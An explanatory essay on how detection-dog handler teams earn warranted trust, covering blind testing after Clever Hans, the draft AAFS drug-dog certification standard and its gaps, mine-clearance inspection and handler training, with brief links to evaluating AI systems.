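# How handler-animal teams earn warranted trust, and what AI evaluation can borrow from them

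## What does it mean to trust a working animal for good reason?

A detection dog is trained to search for a particular odour and show a person where it is. Police forces, armies, customs services, conservation projects and medical researchers use them to find explosives, drugs, landmines, human remains, endangered species and some diseases. The dog works with a handler, who directs the search and reports the result. A handler-dog team is one named person and one named dog that train, take tests and work together.

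Other people then act on what the team reports. They clear a terminal, open a crate or walk across a field, though neither they nor the handler can smell what the dog smelled.

### One search

*(In)tangible Teamwork* (Paul, 2024) describes a search by a police team in training. It is one of many scenes Paul recorded while visiting explosives-dog teams, mostly in Germany. The dog waits on a long leash until its handler tells it to move. The handler runs two fingers along the first few objects to show where the search begins. The dog sets off, then suddenly freezes in front of an object. The handler takes this to mean that the dog has found the target odour. He sounds a clicker, which ends the freeze, and rewards the dog with a treat, loud praise and play.

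Before a handler can report an odour, the dog must recognise it and the handler must recognise the change in the dog's behaviour. The AAFS Standards Board, which writes standards for forensic work in the United States, defines an alert in its glossary *Crime Scene/Death Investigation* (2017) as a characteristic change in the dog's behaviour in response to a trained odour, "as interpreted by the canine handler". The change may begin well before the trained response, such as a freeze or a sit, and its pattern can differ from one dog to the next. Many handlers report a target on this early change alone. Lazarowski, Krichbaum and colleagues (2020) explain in *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* that waiting for the full response could be too dangerous in a real bomb search.

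The dog can make errors at several points in its work. The review *Behavioral and Cognitive Factors That Affect the Success of Scent Detection Dogs* divides that work into four tasks: searching the area, locating the target odour, following it to its source, and alerting there without alerting to anything else. A dog that misses a target may have failed to recognise the odour, or it may never have encountered it because an impatient handler hurried it past or skipped a corner. The final report alone does not show which happened. Lazarowski and colleagues describe two ways researchers have tried to find out. One group posted an inconspicuous observer to note whether the handler had brought the dog within reach of each hidden target. Another chose spots unknown to the handlers and recorded whether the dog checked them.

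The dog may also respond to the wrong thing. In a preliminary study that the same review cites, dogs trained on low levels of an explosive were actually detecting plasticisers, residues from the pipettes used to prepare the samples. Such a dog freezes just as it would for the explosive, and it would pass every test whose samples came from the same pipettes. A dog may also detect the right odour some way from its source, because warm air can lift the odour and carry it off.

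The handler also has to read the dog correctly. In a test that Paul watched, a handler did not act on his dog's slight physical hesitation. He moved on along the objects, signalled the dog to keep going against its initial will, and failed the test. The opposite mistake is to see a sign where there is none. Lazarowski and colleagues warn that an observer who knows a target is near is more likely to notice a change of behaviour. They would therefore accept such a change as evidence only from a handler who does not know where the targets are.

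### "What does the dog smell?"

Many handlers asked Paul some version of this question. One man with more than forty years in the work kept returning to it. Most handlers regarded it as a mystery they had to accept.

The dog is opaque in that its handler can see what it does and knows which samples it trained on, but cannot ask it what it smells, check its answer with a human nose, or tell which component of a sample it has learned. The odour of an explosive is never pure, because it is mixed with odours from the container, impurities, gloves and whoever put it there. A police handler told Paul that "we can never be sure what we are conditioning for". According to Paul, the dog may be responding to the material that carries the sample, an adulterant, the target itself, or something it has noticed in the handler.

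Experiments can reduce this uncertainty, though slowly. Researchers can't observe a dog's perception directly, but they can change the samples and see how the dog responds. Using clean gloves and empty containers as distractors shows whether the dog has learned the smell of the packaging. Fresh samples from another manufacturer show whether it has learned one particular batch. In a cancer-detection study that Lazarowski and colleagues discuss, the dogs' accuracy dropped when the researchers brought in samples from new patients, which suggested that the dogs had memorised the individual old samples instead of learning the smell of the disease. Each such test rules out one wrong explanation, but those that nobody has thought to test remain possible.

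### Warranted trust and calibrated reliance

In September 1982, after the Falklands War, the scientist Solly Zuckerman publicly declared that dogs "can never be the mine hunter's best friend". He cited experiments he had overseen for the British Ministry of Defence in the 1950s. Peter Norbury, who had commanded an army mine-dog platoon in 1944 and 1945, replied that his dogs had consistently found mines in all sorts of conditions, and he offered to present his intact feet as proof. *In Dogs We Trust?* (Kirk, 2013) traces the quarrel back to the Second World War and finds it still unsettled.

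Norbury's intact feet are some evidence that the dogs were reliable, since a man who keeps walking behind dogs that miss mines is likely to lose his feet. But the evidence is weak, because officers whose dogs had failed were less likely to be able to write letters in 1982, and we can't tell how many mines the dogs missed in places where nobody later stepped. His trust may have been perfectly justified, but it is hard to say what would justify it.

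Research on automation offers some useful terms for describing trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. They define reliance as behaviour. An operator can trust a machine without relying on it, for example when there is no time to switch it on. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the agent can do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted its navigation system too much and did not intervene when it malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills trusted automatic controllers too little and lost the benefit of them by rejecting them.

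Calibrated reliance is the behavior that corresponds to such trust. It means relying on an agent where it is likely to be right and checking or overruling it where it is not. Beyond a correct overall level of trust, Lee and See also want trust to vary between an agent's functions and to change as its capability changes. A handler who trusts the dog in a cool luggage hall but doubts it on hot tarmac, where it pants and so sniffs less well, comes closer to this than one who trusts it equally everywhere.

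Trust can match ability by luck. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore define trust as warranted only if the agent's trustworthiness causes it. Their test is to change the agent's ability and see whether the trust changes too. Someone who trusts a program because its screen looks expensive will still trust it after its predictions get worse, so that trust was unwarranted even if the program was good at first. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise holds that trust can be appropriate to the agent's ability without being warranted.

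The test also applies to dogs. Suppose that contaminated training samples have gradually taught a dog the wrong odour. If the handler's trust falls as the results worsen, the trust depended on the dog's ability. If the trust stays the same whatever the dog does, it depended on something else. A dog's reliability can affect the handler's opinion only through some sign of it, so in practice warranted trust is trust based on evidence of the agent's reliability at the task in question.

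Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of evidence for trust. A person may follow the agent's reasoning and find it sound, or may observe its results, as a patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. A dog offers no reasoning to follow, so its handler has to rely on results. Trust based on results is, as they put it, in essence trust in the evaluation scheme, so a high score on a poor test warrants very little trust.

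Much AI testing is model-only evaluation, which tests a system's outputs without the people who will use it. Like dog handlers, those users depend on an agent whose workings they cannot inspect, and in both cases the outcome depends on how the person interprets what the agent gives them.

### Affection, confidence and familiarity

Handlers are usually fond of their dogs, confident in them, and know them better than anyone else does, but none of this is yet evidence that the dog finds explosives. In *Search Dog Handlers Show Positive Bias When Scoring Their Own Dog's Performance* (Clark, Sibbald and Rooney, 2020), twelve trainee handlers watched videos of training searches and scored both their own dog and a partner's dog. For overall ability, the handlers gave their own dogs 7.1 out of 10, slightly more than the 6.8 the partners gave the same dogs. The results of a second study, with nine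 other trainees and three independent raters, are more troubling. When ranking how distracted each dog was, the other handlers agreed almost exactly with the independent raters (a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement), while the dogs' own handlers agreed with the raters much less (0.45). For overall ability, the own handlers' ranking had no useful relation to the raters' (−0.11).

The study covered only nine dogs, and the pattern did not hold on every measure. On four of the eight, including the dog's response to commands and its confidence in its surroundings, the dogs' own handlers agreed with the raters better than other handlers did, though on two of those four neither group agreed with them much. The measures were also ratings of behaviour, not counts of targets found. Still, when judging how distracted a dog was and how independently it searched, the same people applied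 the same scale well to other dogs and much less well to their own, so a lack of skill cannot fully explain those results.

Confidence can also change too easily. Lazarowski and colleagues point out that a handler who has just reported a false alert may hesitate to report the next alert, though a single error is weak evidence of a dog's general accuracy. Familiarity is more complicated because it can improve a team's performance. In *You Are Not My Handler!*, three of nine dogs did not work at all for the second of two handlers. But finding out whether a familiar team performs well still requires counting how often it is right.

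### Hits, false alerts and blank searches

In a hypothetical test, a team searches fifty closed rooms, ten of which contain a target. It reports nine of the ten targets, so its hit rate, the share of targets it finds and reports, is 90 per cent. It also reports a target in four of the forty empty rooms, so its false alert rate, the share of places without a target where it reports one, is 10 per cent.

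The hit rate and the false alert rate can each mislead on their own. A team that reported a target in every room would have a perfect hit rate, and one that never reported anything would have no false alerts. Even together, the two rates do not show how likely a given alert is to be right. Here nine of the thirteen alerts were right, about 69 per cent, but this figure, the positive predictive value, would fall if targets were rarer. False alerts are also harder to measure outside a laboratory. An open field has no fixed number of places without a target, so a strict false alert rate cannot be calculated. Assessors can count responses to planted distractors instead, but the dog may not come across all of them.

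A test's design can also give away the answer. Suppose a test always hides a target in exactly one of five boxes in a row. A dog that has smelled no target at the first four can correctly alert at the fifth without using its nose, and the handler can make the same inference. Lazarowski and colleagues report that dogs tend to alert falsely at the last position in a row. The remedy is the blank search, a test or training search with no target. Every alert in a blank search is false, and a team that regularly encounters them can no longer assume there is a target to find.

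### Clever Hans and blind testing

The most famous error in the study of animal abilities was the belief that a horse named Hans, in Berlin in the early 1900s, could read, count and do arithmetic. Hans answered questions by tapping a front foot, and *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) reports the experiments that explained how he did it.

Pfungst showed the horse Hans cards with numbers on them. Hans answered correctly 98 per cent of the time when the questioner knew the number and 8 per cent when nobody present could see the card. To test addition, Pfungst and the horse's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, each whispered one number into Hans's ear, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, and 29 of 31 when asked again once the men knew the totals. Tests with large blinders then showed that Hans relied on sight. He answered 89 per cent of questions correctly when he could see the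 questioner and 6 per cent when he could not.

After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward very slightly, which cued Hans to start tapping. When Hans reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. These movements were involuntary, and spectators who did not know what to look for never saw them. Von Osten had seen many correct answers and believed Hans was working them out, but they showed a real ability to respond to these movements instead.

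In a smaller, lesser-known series in the same book, Pfungst gave Hans fourteen dates and asked for the day of the week. Hans got four right, although Pfungst did not know the answers himself. The horse's keeper happened to be standing there and knew the days for those four dates. With more remote dates, which the keeper could not work out either, Hans stopped answering correctly. This suggests that the answer has to be kept from everyone present, not just the questioner.

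This is the difference between the two kinds of blind test that dog programmes use. In a single-blind test, the assessor knows where the targets are but the handler does not. In a double-blind test, nobody who could influence the team knows where the targets are, or whether there are any. Working teams often prefer the single-blind test because the assessor can confirm a correct alert at once, so the handler can reward the dog while it still connects the reward with the alert. But an assessor who is in the room and knows the answer is in the keeper's position, and may cue the dog or the handler. Of the two, only the double-blind test matches a real search in that nobody knows the answer.

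A blind test can be simple. The IAABC Foundation's *How the Clever Hans Effect Leads to Errors in Canine Scent Detection* describes a routine where one trainer hides the odour, writes down the locations, seals them in an envelope and leaves. A second trainer watches the search, and they open the envelope only after the handler has recorded every alert. The drawback is that nobody present can tell during the search whether the dog has earned its reward. Some researchers solve this by having the handler call out the dog's choice to a person out of sight, who has the answers and says whether it is correct. The reward then comes a few moments late, so the dog has to be trained to get used to the delay.

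## What must a handler and dog do to be certified?

Someone who relies on a detection dog rarely has time to study its results, so they usually ask whether the team is certified. A certificate is only as good as the test required to earn it. The AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Training and Certification of Canine Detection of Illicit Drugs* (2025), or Standard 086, describes such a test in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

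The AAFS Standards Board's *ASB Standard 086* (2025) is a draft. The Board took comments on it until 24 November 2025, and no final edition seems to have appeared by November 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, still lists 086 as under development on its page for the *Dogs & Sensors Subcommittee*. In May 2026, NIST's *OSAC Standards Bulletin* (2026) announced the final edition of a related standard, for dogs that find human remains, but not of 086.

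In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, while "should" marks a recommendation that a certifying body can ignore and still claim to follow the standard. Several of the best safeguards in the draft are recommendations.

### Where the rules come from

The draft is based on guidelines by SWGDOG, the Scientific Working Group on Dog and Orthogonal Detector Guidelines, which worked from 2004 to 2014. (An orthogonal detector is an instrument, such as a spectrometer, that checks for the same substance by another method.) In 2014 NIST created the Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science (OSAC) to replace separate working groups. OSAC's subcommittee on dogs and sensors took over SWGDOG's guidelines and turned them into draft standards. The AAFS Standards Board revises, votes on and publishes these drafts, and OSAC can then add them to its registry of recommended standards.

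Standard 088, from 2020, is the general framework for all detection dogs. According to AAFS's *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 088*, it sets minimum requirements for training, testing and records, which each organisation adapts to its own work. Standard 092, the AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Training and Certification of Canine Detection of Explosives* (2021), adds the detail for bomb dogs, as 086 would for drug dogs. One purpose of these standards was to spare courts from choosing between conflicting protocols.

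Other American bodies still certify dogs under their own rules, so the word "certified" does not always mean the same thing.

### Who takes the test and who judges it

Under the draft, the certificate covers one named handler and one named dog and lasts a year. A handler who works with two dogs has to pass separately with each. If the handler falls ill and a colleague takes the dog out, the new pair is not certified.

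A dog's change of behaviour may be peculiar to that dog, so a person who reads one dog well may misread another. Some dogs will not work for a second person at all, as in the experiment with nine dogs and two handlers. Neither a test of the dog alone nor a written exam for the handler would catch these failures.

Certification lasts only a year because a team's performance can decline as the dog ages, the handler picks up bad habits, or contaminated samples gradually shift what the dog has learned. The Board gives no evidence that a year is the right interval, though, and a team can deteriorate much faster. Teams therefore still need maintenance training, for which the draft sets a minimum of 16 hours a month.

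The certifying official must not be routinely involved in training the team. A trainer who has spent months with a team wants it to pass and knows its weak points well enough to avoid testing them, perhaps without noticing. But the rule doesn't prevent the official from working for the same police department, which may badly need another certified dog.

Before the search starts, the handler has to tell the official what the dog's trained response looks like, for example a sit or a stare. Otherwise a handler could decide afterwards that a pause had been the response all along. IPCA (2025), another American certifying body, has the official record a find only when the handler says "alert" and points out the location.

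### What the official hides, and where

A drug-dog team must pass at least three assessments. One takes place in rooms and one around vehicles. The certifying body chooses the third from four options: bags or parcels, lockers, an open area, or an odour recognition test, in which the dog searches a set of identical containers.

The samples must be real cocaine, heroin and methamphetamine, at least five grams of each, and a laboratory must have confirmed what they are. Substitutes that imitate a drug's odour are not acceptable, because a dog that finds the imitation may have learned a feature the drug lacks. Each drug must appear at least once, since a dog that reliably finds cocaine may still miss heroin.

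The official also *should* use samples that the team has never trained on. This guards against memorisation, which was the problem in the cancer-detection study, and against contamination of the old samples. Researchers still lack good ways to check for contamination. NIST's *Standards and guidelines for detection dogs* (2021), a set of slides on the history of these standards, lists methods for monitoring it as a research priority. Using a fresh sample from a different source avoids some of the problem without anyone having to measure contamination.

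The test must be held in a place that is new to the dog and handler. In a familiar training hall, the dog may go straight to the cabinet where it earned a reward last week, and the handler may remember the trainer's favourite hiding places. Odour from earlier sessions may also remain. Because of this leftover odour, if the official has to move a sample during the test, its previous location is excluded from the search. A dog that alerted there might be correctly detecting the odour but would appear to be wrong.

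Before the test, another certified team that is not taking part *should* search the area, a step the Board calls proofing. It is meant to show that the trained odour is present where the official put the samples and absent everywhere else, including the blank rooms. Without proofing, a forgotten trace of cocaine in a supposedly empty room could cause a correct alert to be marked as false, and a sample sealed too tightly could make a miss almost inevitable.

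An obvious weakness of proofing is that it uses another dog as the measuring instrument. If both dogs learned from similar contaminated samples, they may agree and both be wrong. But there may be no better instrument, since the draft accepts that odour can be present at levels too low for laboratory equipment to measure.

The draft also recommends that a non-participating team walk through the area before the first candidate enters. Otherwise, the first candidate would work in an area with less dog scent than later candidates encounter.

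### Distractors and blank rooms

Distractors are things that might attract a dog but are not targets, such as food, toys, gloves or empty packaging. In the odour recognition test for drug dogs, the official places at least three kinds of distractor among at least nine containers. In the bag search, at least one bag must hold a distractor. Clean packaging tests whether the dog has learned the right odour, and food tests whether it will keep searching when tempted.

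The room assessment has at least six rooms. At least two must be blank, and none may hold more than two samples. A team that expects to find something everywhere will eventually produce an alert in a blank room. The handler may not open doors, cupboards or drawers, and has about a minute and a half for every hundred square feet. The time limit makes it harder to keep leading the dog back to the same desk until the dog does something that looks like an alert.

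Handlers must not know the number or location of the samples, but they may still be able to infer some of this. The AAFS Standards Board's explosives standard requires a bag search to have at least ten bags, at least two targets, and at least five bags for every target. A handler who knows these rules and counts ten bags can therefore infer that there are exactly two targets. The drug draft is better in this respect because its bag search may contain two samples, one or none.

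The official in the drug test normally has to check each alert against the answer as soon as the handler reports it. Once the official has confirmed two finds among the bags, a handler who has read the rules knows that the rest are empty and is unlikely to report a false alert. Under the explosives standard, the official may wait until the end of the assessment. This keeps the handler from learning the answers during the test, but the handler then cannot be sure when to reward the dog.

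### The double-blind part

At least one part of the certification *should* be double-blind, and every other part must be at least single-blind. In a single-blind part, the official could give the answer away, as the horse's keeper seems to have done. For example, the official might stop writing when the dog reaches the right locker.

The two standards define the double-blind test differently. The explosives standard requires that the assessor not know the answer. The drug draft also accepts an assessor who knows the answer but can't influence the result, for instance by watching on video or from behind two-way glass. This compromise seems reasonable, because an assessor out of sight can't cue the team by posture but can still confirm a correct alert quickly enough for the dog to get its reward. The draft also requires that the people beside the dog not know the answer, since they could cue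 it themselves.

The bigger weakness is that the word "should" makes some provisions optional. A certifying body could run every part single-blind, use the team's old training samples and skip the proofing, and still meet every firm requirement on these points. Two teams could then hold the same certificate after tests of very different quality. Anyone judging a certificate has to ask for the test record, which must state whether each assessment was single- or double-blind.

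The Board also recommends a double-blind assessment outside the yearly certification routine, every twelve months for drug dogs and every six for explosives dogs.

### The pass mark

To pass a working assessment, a drug-dog team has to find at least 90 per cent of the samples, and its false or unconfirmed alerts must not exceed 10 per cent. The draft allows only one error, either a miss or a false alert, across all the required assessments. The handler should also place each find within about a metre of its source, unless the official judges that wind or other conditions had carried the odour away.

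On the job, an unconfirmed alert may be a correct response to odour that a drug left behind. That explanation is much less plausible in a test, especially after proofing, so the draft counts unconfirmed alerts against the team.

The limits are not entirely consistent. The smallest permitted room assessment may have eight samples, two in each of four rooms. A team that misses one finds 87.5 per cent and fails, although the rule on total errors seems to allow one miss. A search of bags or vehicles never has more than two samples, so a team that misses one finds 50 per cent or less. The one permitted error would therefore nearly always have to be a false alert. Even one false alert may be too many. If the rate is based on the number of empty bags, one false alert among eight is 12.5 per cent. The draft leaves the calculation to Standard 088. The Board could still resolve this before it publishes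 a final edition.

A percentage also means little without the number of samples behind it. Since each of the three drugs must appear once, a certification with only three hidden samples could satisfy the draft. Suppose a team has a 70 per cent chance of finding each sample. It will find all three about 34 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If the official accepts one miss, its chance of finding enough samples rises to about 78 per cent. Three assessments of minimum size can hold at most twelve samples if the third is a bag search, and the same team would find all twelve only about 1.4 per cent of the time.

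A certifying body that hides three samples runs quite a different test from one that hides twelve, even if both announce a 90 per cent pass mark. The explosives standard allows less variation because it requires six kinds of explosive and applies the 90 per cent and 10 per cent limits to the certification as a whole.

Other bodies set different standards. USPCA, an American police-dog association, requires an explosives team to find five of six hidden samples, or 83 per cent. Its judges award points for the dog's response, the alert and the find, and a sample counts as missed if the average score is 17.5 or less out of 35. IPCA gives the official more discretion, since any false alert "may be grounds for certification failure". A team that missed one sample could therefore pass with one body and fail with another.

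The official can also fail a team for reasons that have little to do with odour, such as losing control of the dog or letting it leave the search area. If anyone passes on details of the test, the team's certification ends immediately.

### After a failure

When a team fails, the official has to tell the handler what went wrong, and the trainer then decides how much time the team needs to correct it. The team must complete a written corrective action plan before its next attempt.

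This rule guards against teams passing by luck on repeated attempts. If the team with a 70 per cent hit rate took the three-sample test three times without improving, it would have about a 72 per cent chance of finding all the samples in at least one attempt. Retraining is supposed to improve the team between attempts, so that a later pass reflects a real change. But the draft sets no waiting period or maximum number of attempts, and it only recommends that the trainer or handler document the remedial work. A superficial retraining plan could satisfy the rule. The certificate also looks the same whether a team passed on its first attempt or its fourth, so someone would have to read the records to find out.

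### What the Board admits about its own rules

According to the foreword to the drug draft, its training programmes "have not been validated because there are no validated training programs". Nobody has shown that teams trained this way find more drugs or make fewer errors than teams trained in other ways. The Board collected opinions on best practice from veterinarians, scientists and practitioners, and wrote down what they agreed on.

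The AAFS Standards Board defends this by separating standardisation from validation. If every team follows the same detailed protocol, results should become more consistent between teams and over time, and researchers can study one protocol more easily than fifty. This is a fair argument for having a standard, but it gives little reason to trust the results, because teams that have all learned from the same kind of contaminated sample will consistently make the same mistake.

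The foreword also cites research for its claim that standardised training and testing improve consistency and reliability. The bibliography entry with that number is a review of laboratory methods for profiling illicit drugs, which, judging by its title, has nothing to do with training dogs. This may be a numbering mistake, but the claim has no usable support in the draft as it stands.

Commenters raised the same doubt about the draft of a sister standard, the AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Training and Certification of Canine Detection of Human Remains* (2025). The draft contained the same admission, and they objected that its requirements were untested. The Board's published replies said that the foreword dealt with the point and that its members had voted to have the document. One commenter asked the Board to put "We believe" before a sentence in the foreword. It refused, saying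 that consensus standards promote outcomes based on evidence instead of preconceived opinion. That reply misses the objection, because a vote can establish what experts believe but not whether the rules work, which only tests can settle.

Blank searches, unfamiliar samples and blind assessors are still worthwhile, because each prevents a known kind of error even if the whole programme has not been validated. The numbers, including the one-year term and the 90 per cent pass mark, are harder to defend. The Board itself says that a certified team's alert can help to justify a search or open a line of investigation, but is not enough on its own to charge anyone.

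### Mine-detection animals: checking the ground as well

Mine clearance uses another model. The United Nations issues the International Mine Action Standards to guide national authorities, which write their own versions, such as the Lebanon Mine Action Center's *NMAS 09.40 Guide for the use of MDD* (mine detection dogs) from 2023. Most of the animals are dogs, though some programmes in Africa have used large rats since the late 1990s.

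The national authority accredits the organisation that will do the clearing, after assessing its management, procedures and fieldwork. The animals and their handlers also take an operational test, which has its own document in the international series. So far this resembles the certification of a drug dog, except that the employer must also be approved.

The larger difference is that inspectors check the work afterwards. Mine-clearance programmes distinguish quality assurance, which checks the organisation and its methods, from quality control, which checks the finished product, in this case land that people are about to farm or build on. Inspectors choose parts of the cleared ground and search them again. If they find a mine, the clearance has failed, whatever certificates the team holds, and the organisation has to deal with the rest of the area too.

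| | Drug dogs (draft Standard 086) | Mine-detection animals (international standards) |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs approval | A named handler and dog | The clearing organisation, and its animals with their handlers |
| Who gives it | A certifying body, through an official not routinely involved in the team's training | The national mine action authority or a body acting for it |
| Pass mark | 90% of samples found, at most 10% false or unconfirmed alerts, one error in total | Left to national standards |
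| Check on places the team reported clear | None in the certification rules | Inspectors search a sample of the ground again |

Police do not usually take apart cars that a drug dog has walked past without alerting, so a miss is likely to stay unknown. Sampling gives a mine-clearance programme at least some chance of discovering a miss made under working conditions, where no tester chose the hiding place.

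Inspectors may have only a small chance of finding a mine that a team missed. If a team leaves one mine in a field and inspectors recheck a random tenth of the ground, they will miss it nine times out of ten, even if they find everything in the part they search. A clean sample from one field is weak evidence that the team found every mine. Clean samples from many fields are better evidence about the organisation, but weaker evidence about any one dog if several dogs and human deminers worked on the same land.

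The test beforehand may be too easy if the mines are freshly buried. Military reports from the Second World War stated that dogs found recently laid mines more readily. The demining practitioner Andy Smith suggests that this may be partly because an animal can respond to the disturbed soil, the casing or even a faint trace of the person who laid the mine, as well as to the explosive. A test field therefore needs time to settle before it resembles an old minefield, much longer than the half hour that a drug sample must be in place before a search.

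Smith is also scathing about operators who send a single dog through undergrowth, and accuses the promoters of such methods of refusing to prove them reliable. A common precaution is to have a second dog search the same ground. If each dog misses one mine in ten and their misses are independent, together they miss only one in a hundred. But two dogs trained on the same samples and searching on the same dry afternoon are likely to miss some of the same mines.

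## How do handlers learn to read an animal they cannot question?

Before a team can pass a certification test, the dog has to learn which odours earn a reward, and the handler has to learn what this particular dog does when it smells one. They mostly learn in the same sessions, and either can teach the other bad habits.

### What the dog learns

Detection training works mainly by reward. The *Detection dog guidance note series* from the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises British organisations on security, gives an example. A dog searching a training hall smells a new target odour and pauses to investigate, and the handler immediately throws it a tennis ball. The next time the dog smells the odour, it pauses for longer and gets the ball again. With repetition, the dog learns to freeze beside the odour.

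Timing matters because the dog connects the reward with whatever it was doing just before. Many trainers therefore use a marker, a click or a word such as "yes" that the dog has learned to associate with a reward. The marker can pick out the right moment even if the reward arrives a few seconds later. But a badly timed marker reinforces the wrong behaviour just as effectively, and *Effectiveness of marker training for detection dogs* describes poor timing as a frequent error.

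A handler can also teach the wrong thing without noticing. In another of NPSA's examples, the dog is approaching a hidden sample when it sees the handler getting the ball ready. It tries freezing and gets the ball. After some repetitions, the dog freezes whenever the handler reaches for the ball, and anyone watching would think it had found the odour.

The dog must learn to search as well as to recognise odours. The AAFS Standards Board's draft on drug dogs requires practice in buildings, around vehicles and in open areas, in different weather and for different lengths of time. It also requires enough obedience training for the handler to control the dog safely.

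### What the handler learns

The same draft requires handlers to learn to "read the canine", which means recognising how its behaviour changes when it detects something. They also study how weather and air movement carry odour, how to use the lead and their voice, when to give a reward, and how their own expectations can influence the dog.

A dog's trained alert, such as sitting, is easy to see, but the change of behaviour that comes before it is harder to spot. Sucher, Medrano and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from the field*, surveyed and interviewed American explosives-dog handlers, one of whom explained that "you trained for the alert, but then you read the change". On smelling explosives, one dog may slow down and close its mouth while another whips its head round, and either may do something similar on smelling food. The handler has to learn to tell their particular dog's reaction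 to explosives from its reaction to other smells.

In training, unlike in most real searches, someone can tell the handler whether they read the dog correctly. If the dog hesitates at a locker and the handler walks on, the trainer can point out that the sample was in that locker. After enough of these corrections, the handler starts to notice the hesitation. NPSA's model training record has one column for targets the dog missed and another for targets the dog responded to but the handler missed. A dog that misses targets needs more work on the odour, while a handler who misses the dog's responses needs more practice at watching the dog. In the completed example, a fictional Labrador called Jerry recognises his target easily, but the instructor wants his handler to get better at reading him.

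Over several months, such records can also show the conditions in which a dog works badly, such as a noisy venue or a certain kind of packaging. The handler is sometimes one of these conditions. One handler whom Sucher and colleagues interviewed said that a dog can sense its handler's frustration and becomes frustrated too. Many of the handlers interviewed thought dogs needed more breaks during tests, especially in the heat, though several others complained that the tests were too short to show whether a dog had stamina.

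### Why certified teams have to keep training

The AAFS Standards Board's draft requires at least 16 hours of maintenance training a month. These hours can include obedience, agility and education for the handler, so a team could meet the requirement with very little odour work. Handlers may also do some of the training alone, but the draft does not class this as best practice and requires them to combine it with supervised sessions, presumably because a handler who overlooks a dog's hesitation will not correct that mistake without help.

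Nearly everything about these sessions is supposed to vary, including the place, the time of day, the length of the search, the amount and origin of the drug, how it is hidden, how long it has been there and which distractors are nearby. A dog can learn from anything that reliably comes before a reward, so the target odour should be the only dependable clue. If every training sample is large and in a drawer, a strong smell from a drawer predicts the reward just as well as the drug itself does. One handler complained to Sucher and colleagues that many people just "put a pound in a drawer" and run the dog past it.

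Blank searches need care, because a dog that never finds anything may stop trying. NPSA describes an experiment in which dogs trained on four odours searched the same workplace every day for six weeks without encountering any of them. When the researchers put the targets back, the dogs found only 23 per cent. On two training days elsewhere during those weeks, they had found every target, so they still knew the odours. They seem to have learned that searching the workplace was not worth the effort. They still appeared to be searching normally, so a handler might not have noticed the decline. They needed six searches with targets present to recover.

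This is close to a bomb dog's normal work. One handler told Sucher and colleagues about searching about 500 cars, none of which contained explosives.

Two other groups of dogs in the same experiment did find targets at the workplace. One group regularly encountered the three explosives there, and the other only the fourth odour, which was not an explosive. After six weeks both groups found more than 80 per cent of the targets, and they did equally well on the explosives. NPSA therefore suggests training the dog on an extra, harmless odour, such as a few drops of essential oil on cotton wool, and hiding samples of it during real searches. The dog then gets an occasional reward without anyone having to place explosives in an airport. NPSA also recommends rewarding only about three quarters of correct alerts in training once the dog knows its job, so that it gets used to unrewarded alerts.

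### Recognising the same odour in a different sample

A detection dog has to discriminate, ignoring odours that are not targets, and generalise, recognising a target in forms it has not met before. These demands conflict. If a trainer rewards the dog for only one batch of an explosive, it may become so precise that it ignores the next batch, but if the trainer rewards it for anything similar, it will alert too often.

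One handler told Sucher and colleagues that dogs trained on actual fireworks found them reliably, but dogs trained only on related chemicals, such as chlorates and perchlorates, sometimes ignored fireworks. This is an anecdote, but it fits with research cited in the same paper, in which how well dogs generalised from one odour to another depended on the chemical similarity of the odours, the training samples and the individual dog.

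A dog may also learn an incidental cue that accompanies every sample. In FIU News' *New study reveals gaps in bomb-sniffing dog training, resources* (2025), Lauryn DeGreeff, a chemist at Florida International University, compares training samples to baking soda in a fridge. Samples kept in one place pick up a shared "storage scent", and a dog that has learned this smell may miss fresh material. The trainer's scent can also become a cue if the trainer handles the samples without gloves.

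The cue can even be novelty. One handler thought her dog had alerted to an unfamiliar type of sample container because anything unusual had tended to bring a reward in training.

Fresh samples from several sources help, but real explosives can be hard to obtain, so many teams also use substitutes. Chemists can compare a substitute with the real material, but someone still has to test the substitute on dogs, because the compounds that instruments detect most easily are not necessarily the ones a dog uses.

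### A short course on sealed parcels

Even a dog that knows an odour well may fail to find it in a new kind of search. In *Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches*, Bunker, Calabrese and colleagues (2026) tested this with thirteen certified explosives teams in Texas and Florida. In an earlier trial, dogs had often nudged or sniffed the top of a taped box and moved on. That works on training boxes with loosely folded flaps, but odour escapes from a taped box mainly at the seams and corners.

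Each team first searched ten taped boxes in a single-blind test. One box held 50 grams of the plastic explosive C4, one held 50 grams of TNT, and the other eight held distractors. Together, the teams found 7 of the 26 targets.

The researchers then put the same amounts of explosive in plastic ammunition boxes with holes in the lids. All thirteen teams found the C4. Only five had found it in the taped parcels, so the other eight had missed it there even though they could recognize C4. Only two teams found the TNT, so the researchers gave the dogs extra training on it.

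The parcel training used six rows of three boxes, with one target in each row. The first target box for each explosive had six slits in a corner, the next had four, and the last had two shorter ones, so presumably less odour escaped each time. At first the handlers marked and rewarded the dog for sniffing at the slits. In the last row for each explosive, they waited for the full trained response. Each dog had less than half an hour of training, including the work on TNT.

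| Taped parcels, thirteen teams | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| C4 found | 5 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| TNT found | 2 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| All targets found | 7 of 26 (27%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |
| False alerts | 5 on 104 boxes | 14 on 104 boxes |

Eight teams improved, five stayed the same and none got worse. If getting better and getting worse had been equally likely, all eight changes would have gone in the same direction less than 1 per cent of the time. Taken separately, the gains for C4 and TNT were not statistically significant.

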